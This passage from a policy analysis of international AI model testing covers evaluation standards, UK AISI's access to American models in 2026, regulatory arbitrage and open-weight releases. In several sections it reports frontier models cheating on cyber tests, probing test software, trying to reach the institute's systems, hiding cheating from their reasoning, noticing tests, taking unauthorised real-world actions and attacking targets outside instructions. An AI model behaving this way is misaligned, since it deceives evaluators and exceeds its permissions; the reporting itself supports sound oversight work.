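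NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with the developer's own scores, because a large difference may reveal a fault in how the model is running. Singapore's GSM8K score shows why this helps. But an institute that looks for errors only when its score differs from the developer's could confirm a developer's figure that is wrong.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of ability. It doesn't explain how to interpret results, so it sets no pass marks. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. A government deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release would want several of these. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement similarly found it easiest to share results from tests with fixed steps.

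Even for automated tests, NAAIMES doesn't settle whether using a cheaper version of a test is good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's institute suggests starting with the decision the test should inform, and running small tests before expensive ones. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that members agreed they need to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but hadn't yet agreed on how to do it. The network plans to work on agents next.

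Another difficulty is how much to disclose. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results, but to withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons or new ways to break safeguards. Publishing questions also lets developers train on them. Other states may therefore get the least public evidence for the findings they most need to check. The institutes could share such material confidentially if they trusted each other's security.

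### Models that cheat or notice the test

A foreign result is also hard to rely on if the model found a way around the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cyber tests in which a model had to find a hidden code by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for five models, over 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

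Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the test software for the answer. In a test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half of the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

The rates include unsuccessful attempts. UK AISI reads the transcripts behind its published results by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. A foreign government that receives only the score has to trust that someone checked the transcripts. Checking also takes time, which evaluators may not have if a developer wants to release a model within days.

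Even when testers catch the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a software task, in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. The answer was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. It considered none of the three figures reliable. Two countries that both restricted models above 100 hours could reach opposite decisions from the same transcripts if they counted cheating differently.

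METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve its report. The review didn't change METR's conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. A state that receives a test result from abroad would need to know whether the developer had a similar right to block conclusions.

Some models also detect that they are being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In the agent exercise, reviewers of the English results found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to recognize that its surroundings were simulated. One agent created a false identity for a social security application and described this as an exercise. The simulation may have made that agent look more dangerous than it would be in real use, but a model that behaves well only because it has detected the test is more worrying. NAAIMES warns that a model may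 be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that researchers can't yet measure this awareness well.

If two institutes run the same test, they can compare their scores, but the same misleading result could fool both. They could therefore share one set of tasks for comparison, while each keeps a private set that it changes regularly. If a model did well on the shared tasks but badly on either institute's private ones, both institutes would have reason to read the transcripts.

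## British access to American models before release

Two institutes can compare their results only if both have access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models before release because the developers allow it. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The White House dropped the request in October, but the dispute showed that a developer's home government can decide who else may test a model. The usual account of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms seek out a lenient regulator, omits this risk.

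### The joint tests of 2024

Britain once had early access to American models. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*, Anthropic gave the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute in mid-2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

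The US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran their own tests in parallel, compared methods and discussed what the findings meant. The tests of Claude covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests of o1 covered the same areas except safeguards.

In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say only that they had "a limited period of access". They spent part of it dealing with o1's frequent formatting errors and misuse of the software tools. The teams ran trial tests, adjusted their prompts, ran all the tests, fixed more faults and ran them all again. They thought a longer period would have allowed clearer conclusions.

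| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |

The hacking figures count a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. o1 did better than earlier models on the American test, mainly because it solved three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved. It did no better than they did on the British tests, and did worse on the easier challenges. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since ten percentage points on the American test is only four challenges. But a government with just one set of results could have misjudged the trend.

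The British team had written 32 of its 47 challenges privately, so those were less likely to have been in o1's training data than the public set the American team used. The two sets of results were not fully independent, because the American team built its test agents with Inspect, the British institute's software, and a fault in Inspect could have misled both teams.

OpenAI saw the initial findings before it released o1, and the public saw them 13 days after the release. The British institute did not publish its biology results. o1's score at the apprentice level is also in doubt, because the official summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives it as 36% and the technical report gives it as 46%. A foreign official who read only the summary would have thought that o1 scored ten points below the best comparison model, but in the technical report their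 scores are equal.

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release. As in the network's joint exercises, the testers did not grant approvals, so there was none for a developer to seek from a more lenient country.

### American testing in the summer of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary testing framework. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

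A week later Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the department was concerned that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

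The controls lasted 19 days. Testing remained voluntary, but developers now knew that the government could take a model off the market within days of its launch. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

On 3 August the White House said that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished. The tests measure how well a model can hack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The government did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

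This secrecy matters for any plan to rely on American results. A British official who heard only that a model had passed the American test would not know the prompts, scoring rules or effort behind the result, and would have no result for biology.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released its next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in early September. They were again one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general release, while only vetted users could get direct access to Mythos 5.1. Jones reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release.

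AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer. But Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a test of Fable measures the safeguards more than the underlying model's abilities. AISI needs the developer's help to test the model without the safeguards.

OpenAI was still providing that help. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the filters against hacking requests switched off.

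Politico explained Anthropic's decision on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let the US government test new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Three more models had come out on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

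The date of the White House's request is unclear. If the request came before September, the White House must have treated GPT-6 Astra differently, perhaps because American testers had already finished with that model. If it came later, Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 for some other reason. The company's announcement said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible, which suggests that the government had a say in who received the model, whenever the formal request was made.

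### The reasons each side gave

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The official added that the models came from American companies and that securing US systems first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That was not the practice in 2024, when the British tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent their results to Washington.

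Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The British government said little in public at first. The Cabinet Office told Jones that AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic, to make models safer.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech on 12 October that he wanted Britain to become one of the hardest countries in the world to attack with AI. He set up a task force to protect government systems. In two pilots, officials had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Both governments therefore wanted early access for much the same reason, to find holes in their own defences before an attacker did.

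By the time of the speech, the White House had reversed its request. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October and said that Narayan had lobbied for it. American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the American reasons for the change are unknown.

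*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Narayan as "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two press reports. Anthropic's cooperation was interrupted for about 40 days, counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. The two companies released at least five models between them in that time.

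### Access to later models

The reversal allowed companies to share their models with AISI but did not require it. The record up to early December suggests that both resumed.

| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | Not submitted before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request |
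| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | AISI tests appear in Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November (system card) | AISI published results on 1 December |

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on British testing. Anthropic's cards mainly describe tests done before release, so AISI probably had the model before 9 November.

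AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off, which required OpenAI's cooperation. The paper does not establish whether AISI had the model before its public release. An institute that receives a model on release day can still produce useful research, but it can no longer get flaws fixed before release.

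### A home state that closes the door

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. Any developer could therefore skip the institute, which would save time and avoid a possibly embarrassing report. Skipping it is easier than forum shopping, because the developer doesn't need to find a friendlier tester or win anyone's approval.

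Companies have nevertheless mostly taken part. A good result from a respected tester may reassure customers and governments, and AISI's engineers may find faults that the company would rather fix before release.

The Mythos 5.1 case is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid British scrutiny. Politico reported that the company appeared to be going along with the White House. The US government had already forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. A company in that position might comply with a request that has no legal force, even if it wanted to work with the British. OpenAI received the same request, so the pressure did not depend on one company's attitude to AISI.

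In this case the home state was restrictive, and its decision still affected other countries. People in Britain could use a model that their own government hadn't been able to examine in full. In the other cases, such as Malta's crypto licensing, the danger was that a home state would be too generous.

Mutual recognition would not have solved this, because in accepting American tests Britain would have been relying on a framework it could not read. An agreement to exchange results would have helped more, but only if the American government kept to it when it thought its own security was at stake.

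AISI has less power than the aviation authorities that accepted the 737 MAX without assessing its flight-control software. Those authorities could have examined the software and refused the aircraft, but AISI has no right to see a model or keep it out of Britain.

The American government has this control only while the model stays on the developer's computers. A developer's home government can delay foreign testing of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 but can't prevent it permanently.

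### Testing in sequence

There is a reasonable security case for letting the home state test a model first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports the strongest overall hacking ability of any model the company had released. A government that tests such a model early can find and repair weaknesses in its own networks while few people have access to the model. Each extra tester also adds to the risk that someone steals access or a test goes wrong.

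Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The incident supports concern about adding testers, but not about British testers in particular, because American developers had similar incidents in their own evaluations. AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

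The security case supports giving the United States access before Britain, but not making Britain wait until after the release. By then, any attacker who gets around the public version's safeguards has abilities that British officials have had no chance to measure. The Commerce Department itself worried in June that users could bypass the previous models' safeguards.

If American testers used all 30 days that the executive order allows, a subsequent British test would either delay the release or finish after it. If they finished in 15, AISI could have the other 15. Companies could also let testing start earlier. METR tested Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release and one day before the news of the White House request. Its summary, METR (2026), is based partly on access to the model itself, so Anthropic had a testable version by then, and two governments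 could have tested it one after the other before the release.

Waiting would also harm Britain less if the first tester shared its findings, as the British did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Washington warned that a new model could break into a common type of server, British officials could start fixing those servers before they had the model.

### What a second tester adds

In the five-state example, each tester wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. At that rate, a second tester cuts the share of unsafe models released from 10% to 1% if the testers' errors are independent and the developer holds a model back whenever either objects. But AISI can't make a developer hold a model back. If the developer acts on only half of the British objections to unsafe models that the Americans missed, the share released is 5.5%. That is still a large improvement for one extra test, but its size depends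 heavily on whether the developer acts on AISI's objections.

There is some evidence that British tests find flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models did, in simulations where it could do no real harm. Nobody has published a list of flaws that British testers caught and American testers missed, which would be the best measure of what the second test adds.

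A foreign tester may also be more willing to report bad news. The American government wants American companies to lead in AI, and it may hesitate as the FAA did over the 737 MAX. AISI, however, needs the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them. It did publish the unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the news that OpenAI had been asked to withhold models, which suggests that this pressure has limits.

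METR could fill part of the gap, but its work on Mythos 5.2 examined how far the model could automate AI research and didn't cover hacking or weapons. It worked under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR is also American, so the White House could make a similar request about its access.

### After a bad result

The British and American governments had very different options if a test went badly. The US government could ask a developer to wait, or it could use export controls, as it did in June. The June action showed that export controls can work quickly, but it also took the models away from people who were using them harmlessly. Export controls also let the government act on evidence that nobody outside it has seen.

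AISI is a research organisation and can't block a release. It can tell the developer about a fault, as it did with o1, and hope for a fix, or it can warn other parts of the British government or publish. The public reports came 25 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is late for anyone who wanted to prepare. Private warnings may have gone out sooner, and delaying publication gives the developer time to repair a fault before attackers read about it.

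The GPT-6.2 Astra test shows how Britain responds to worrying results. AISI had built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, and deliberately left no way in. With its safeguards off, the model broke through in all 12 attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The advice was sensible, but it left organisations at risk to protect themselves.

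Britain could pass a law giving AISI a right of access, for instance by requiring companies to submit models before selling them in the country. This would deal with a developer that preferred to skip the test, but it would help much less if the United States forbade the handover, because the company would then have to break American law or stay out of the British market. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government also planned to call for international regulation. Such regulation would protect British access only if the United States accepted a limit on its power to block it.

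## Where frontier models are released, withheld or downloaded

A developer that objects to a country's rules can keep its model out of that country or release it there later. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Developers therefore do choose among jurisdictions when they deploy, but they have usually treated Europe the same as the United States.

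### Four choices about location

A developer decides where to train a model, where to base the company, where to offer the model as a service, and whether to publish its weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Each choice triggers different rules.

| Choice | Rules that mainly depend on it |
|---|---|
| Where to train | Copyright law, which generally covers copying inside the country |
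| Where to base the company | The home government's powers over its own companies |
| Where to offer a service | The host state's rules on privacy, competition and product safety |
| Whether to publish weights | The developer's licence, and the law wherever someone runs the model |

Training offers the clearest opportunity for arbitrage. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, gives Google Books as a precedent. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence, and showed snippets to European readers without facing European copyright liability for the scanning. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is an open question whether that law covers training abroad. A developer may therefore gain by training outside the EU and selling inside it. The paper names no AI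 company that has moved its training for this reason.

Moving the company itself achieves less. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that these developers must appoint a representative there, but argues that other ways around the Act remain. Where a company is based has more effect on its home government's power over it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets investigators with a warrant demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and US export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

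Within the EU, where a company is based also affects which regulator supervises its use of personal data. Meta's lead privacy regulator is Irish, and Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies have captured that regulator, meaning that it serves their interests. Even if they are right, Meta still faced a long dispute over its AI training.

### Products kept out of the EU

In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it sent EU users more than two billion notices explaining how to opt out. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that in June Meta received an order to pause training on EU data, and then dozens of questions from privacy regulators across the region. Meta said it had briefed EU regulators months earlier and received little feedback.

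In July Meta decided to withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images, audio and video as well as text, from the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It still planned to release the model in Britain, which has a nearly identical privacy law, because it expected less uncertainty there. So Meta objected more to how slowly and unpredictably European authorities applied the law than to the law's wording. GovAI gives a similar explanation for the difference between the EU and the UK.

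Meta excluded EU users from multimodal Llama models for several generations. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, records that the download pages for Llama 3.2 blocked European users. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still withheld the licence for multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there.

But Meta's final terms, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, let a company based outside the EU build a product on the models and sell it in the EU, and even have staff in its EU office do the work. Axios had expected the decision to affect such products too. A Californian company could sell Berliners an app built on a model that a competing start-up in Berlin could not use. European consumers could therefore still encounter the model's flaws, and the decision mainly hurt European developers.

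The clearest recent case is Siri AI, the assistant that Apple announced in June 2026. Apple kept it off iPhones and iPads in the EU but planned to offer it there on Macs and Apple's headset. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access on equal terms.

Apple said that the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. It had proposed phasing in a solution over 18 months, but the Commission had refused. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports the reply of the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier. He said that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption,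 during which Siri AI would have had an advantage over every other assistant on the iPhone.

*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, discussed the dispute on 30 June, when the launch was still blocked. In August the Commission published a Q&A that contradicted Apple's account, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). The dispute was about competitors' access to the phone. Neither side suggested that Siri AI had failed a safety test or that Apple was avoiding one.

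Other delays were shorter or affected only some users. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days after the American launch, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build on it from the first day. OpenAI's video generator Sora, released in late 2024, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK the following January, according to Fortune (2025).

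GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. GovAI had to rely on public sources, which probably include many of the companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit its product isn't ready.

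GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to require safety tests, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the data ended. Markeviciute (2026) similarly says in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the DMA's effects may take years to appear. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in Europe. GovAI thinks American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation is.

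### Adapting, evading or leaving

Regulatory arbitrage lets a company escape a market's rules without losing its customers there, as it would if it stayed out of the market. Lancieri and colleagues build a three-step model around this difference. A government first regulates what happens on its territory. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rules by moving the regulated activity abroad while still supplying the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to what companies do abroad.

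Suppose a developer can earn €100 million a year in a country. Complying with a new rule would cost €30 million, while training its model abroad to avoid the rule would cost €20 million, so it trains abroad. If the government extends the rule to models trained abroad and enforces it, evasion might cost €110 million in fines and legal risk, and the developer would comply. But if compliance cost €120 million, the developer would withdraw from the country, because complying and evading would each cost more than it earns there. The extension stops arbitrage in both cases, but the public gets a product that follows the rule only in the first.

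Evasion is easiest for digital services. Customs officers can seize a car at the border, but gambling websites have long served countries where online gambling is illegal. Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless consider evasion fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond. For example, competition authorities in the United States and the EU began prosecuting foreign cartels that raised domestic prices. Congress passed the CLOUD Act after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI.

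The international version of the model adds competition between governments. Companies can share the gains from arbitrage with a lenient country by bringing it jobs and exports. This encourages its government to loosen the rules further while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland's low taxes and light regulation as an example, and say that Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with their own incentives.

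The outcome depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies save by selling one product everywhere. Countries may keep separate rules and tolerate some arbitrage, agree on common rules, adopt those of one large market, or split into incompatible regimes. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation, probably among allies, because governments see AI as a national security issue.

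This framework sorts outcomes more than it offers a testable theory, since it has no measure of what compliance or evasion will cost. It also treats withdrawal as more drastic than it has been in practice. Apple withheld one feature but kept selling iPhones in Europe. Meta excluded European developers but could still reach European consumers through other companies' products. Such partial withdrawals cost companies little, so companies can also use them to pressure regulators. Lancieri and colleagues describe Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold their models as threats that accompany lobbying.

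### When a large market's rules spread

After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them on new iPhones everywhere, starting with the iPhone 15. This is an example of the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide. Siri AI is a counterexample, because Apple withheld it in the EU instead of giving rival assistants the required access.

The likely reason is that switching off software by region is much cheaper than producing two kinds of phone. Meta separated its European licensees from everyone else with a few lines of legal text. The argument for the Brussels effect holds only if a company can't easily divide its product in this way, and AI services are often easy to divide.

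European law appears to have some influence on AI companies' privacy policies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still use terms from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It found few signs of the AI Act, which only Mistral, a French company, mentioned explicitly. But a developer can easily adopt legal terms without changing how it trains models. Privacy policies are also an odd place to look for the AI Act's influence, particularly in 2025, when many of its duties were new or had not yet taken effect.

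Testing requirements might spread more easily than privacy or competition rules. A developer usually trains one model for many countries, so a test for the EU's AI Office can reveal a flaw that also affects users in Brazil. If the developer fixes the flaw by retraining the model, users everywhere benefit. But the developer could instead add a filter that runs only in Europe, and there is no good evidence yet of which it would choose.

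Control over market access gives a government leverage only over companies that would be hurt by losing customers there. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, describes a scenario in which developers of open models gradually adopt more responsible release practices to protect their reputations and their access to Europe. This is plausible for a developer that also sells online services to European businesses, but one that only gives its model away loses no revenue if Europe forbids the download.

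### Models that anyone can download

Jurisdiction matters much less once a developer has published a model's weights. Meta's licence could forbid European companies to use Llama, and a website could refuse downloads from European addresses, but a copy downloaded elsewhere works just as well in Europe. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban those who misuse it or withdraw it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

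Openness also has benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their needs, and no government can take away a copy they already have. The Decoder reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack.

The danger depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using external data, found that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

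In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from technical novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It then looked for closed models with similar scores and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

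UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The four-month gap therefore doesn't mean that an open-weight model would match those two by August. A joint test that July by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models. According to The Decoder, an analysis by the American institute found that Chinese models had become better at hacking since early 2025 but consistently stayed behind American ones.

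### If a state with open-weight developers stays outside

Suppose the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan agree that their developers will not release a frontier model until it has passed joint tests, but China does not take part. In January the testers find that a closed model can break into company networks, and its developer delays the release to improve the safeguards. If the gap AISI reports holds, a Chinese developer could publish the weights of a model with similar abilities between May and August.

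In this example, a two-month delay would protect the public for its full length, but a one-year delay would do so for only the first four to seven months. After that, attackers could use the open-weight model while defenders were still waiting for the closed one. The state outside the agreement therefore limits how long the members' tests can protect anyone. The members never agreed to accept Chinese decisions about AI, but once the weights are public, those decisions affect them much as they would under mutual recognition.

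*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the length of the delay also depends on the attacker. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 along with six smaller versions, which put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any single American laboratory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs far more powerful hardware. A foreign intelligence service could probably run it within days, while a lone criminal might have to rent servers or wait for a smaller version. The paper therefore recommends recording both when a model's weights are released and when each kind of user can run it.

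A country with no developer near the frontier can stay outside the agreement with little immediate effect. Its absence would matter more if a developer moved there to publish a model that the developer's home government would have stopped. None of the cases above involves such a move, but it would be easy, because publishing weights takes little more than a website.

The best time to control a model is before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those 11 days it could still have blocked users or withdrawn the model. British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 before the weights came out, though they had no power to stop the release. Outsiders can therefore examine a foreign model without a treaty.

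After publication, governments can still regulate companies in their territory that host the model or build products on it. Large models need a lot of computing power, so cloud providers may notice some misuse. These controls work better against businesses than against criminals or foreign governments, which can run their own copies on private machines. Before publishing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that users with access to the weights can often undo this training easily.

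If the first institute to see a new hacking ability in a closed model warns other countries at once, those countries have perhaps four to seven months to repair their systems before anyone can download an open-weight model with a similar ability.

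## Proposals to keep the least strict state from setting the standard

A country outside an agreement on AI testing can shorten the time that the agreement provides protection, as the example of open-weight models showed. Some proposals would put economic pressure on lenient countries until they raised their standards. Others would instead give other countries a way to refuse lenient countries' approvals. Governments have used economic pressure against money laundering for decades, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

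### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would audit countries, while national regulators continued to supervise companies. The audits would check whether a country had adopted minimum international standards for AI and could enforce them. The proposal is modeled partly on shipping, where the International Maritime Organization audits how states regulate their ships, and foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short.

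The new organisation would rely on its members for enforcement, since it could not punish anyone itself. Members would pass laws against importing AI products whose supply chain ran through an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. A developer would then gain little by moving to a lenient country, because it would lose access to the members' markets.

A country without its own experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies. Trager and colleagues expect countries with leading developers to do their own inspections, partly because international inspectors might learn trade secrets. This precaution is sensible, but the organisation would then know least about the most advanced companies. It could also certify a country whose regulator then missed a dangerous product. An audit of American aviation in 2017 would probably have found good laws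 and trained staff, yet the FAA overlooked the danger in the 737 MAX's software.

In a stricter version, a country would have to adopt the trade restrictions to be certified. Treaty members normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a member that failed to enforce the restrictions could lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues warn that the stricter version could also collapse if a few important markets left.

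If meeting the standards costs a country $4 billion a year and it sells $6 billion of AI products to members, it will join, because staying out would cost it more. If a member that buys half of those products then leaves, staying out costs only $3 billion, and the country has a reason to leave too. Its departure shrinks the protected market further, so others may follow.

The scheme would therefore be fragile without the United States. Members would have to ban the American models that many of their own companies use, or make an exception for them. Trager and colleagues think that trade law allows such restrictions if they protect safety and don't discriminate arbitrarily. A ban that applied to small countries but exempted the United States would be hard to defend as non-arbitrary. The threat to withhold chips would also be weaker without the American companies that design most of the advanced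 ones. If China stayed out, members could block Chinese online services, but they could do little about models that people had already downloaded.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Trager and colleagues also take the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model. The G7 founded it to fight money laundering, and it issues 40 recommendations for national laws and institutions. Experts from other countries evaluate each country's laws and then assess 11 outcomes that indicate whether its authorities apply them. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst cases on a "black list".

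FATF cannot fine a country or stop a payment. Much of the pressure on a listed country comes from banks and investors, which may ask customers there more questions or stop dealing with them. EU members can be listed too. FATF put Malta on its grey list in June 2021 and removed it a year later.

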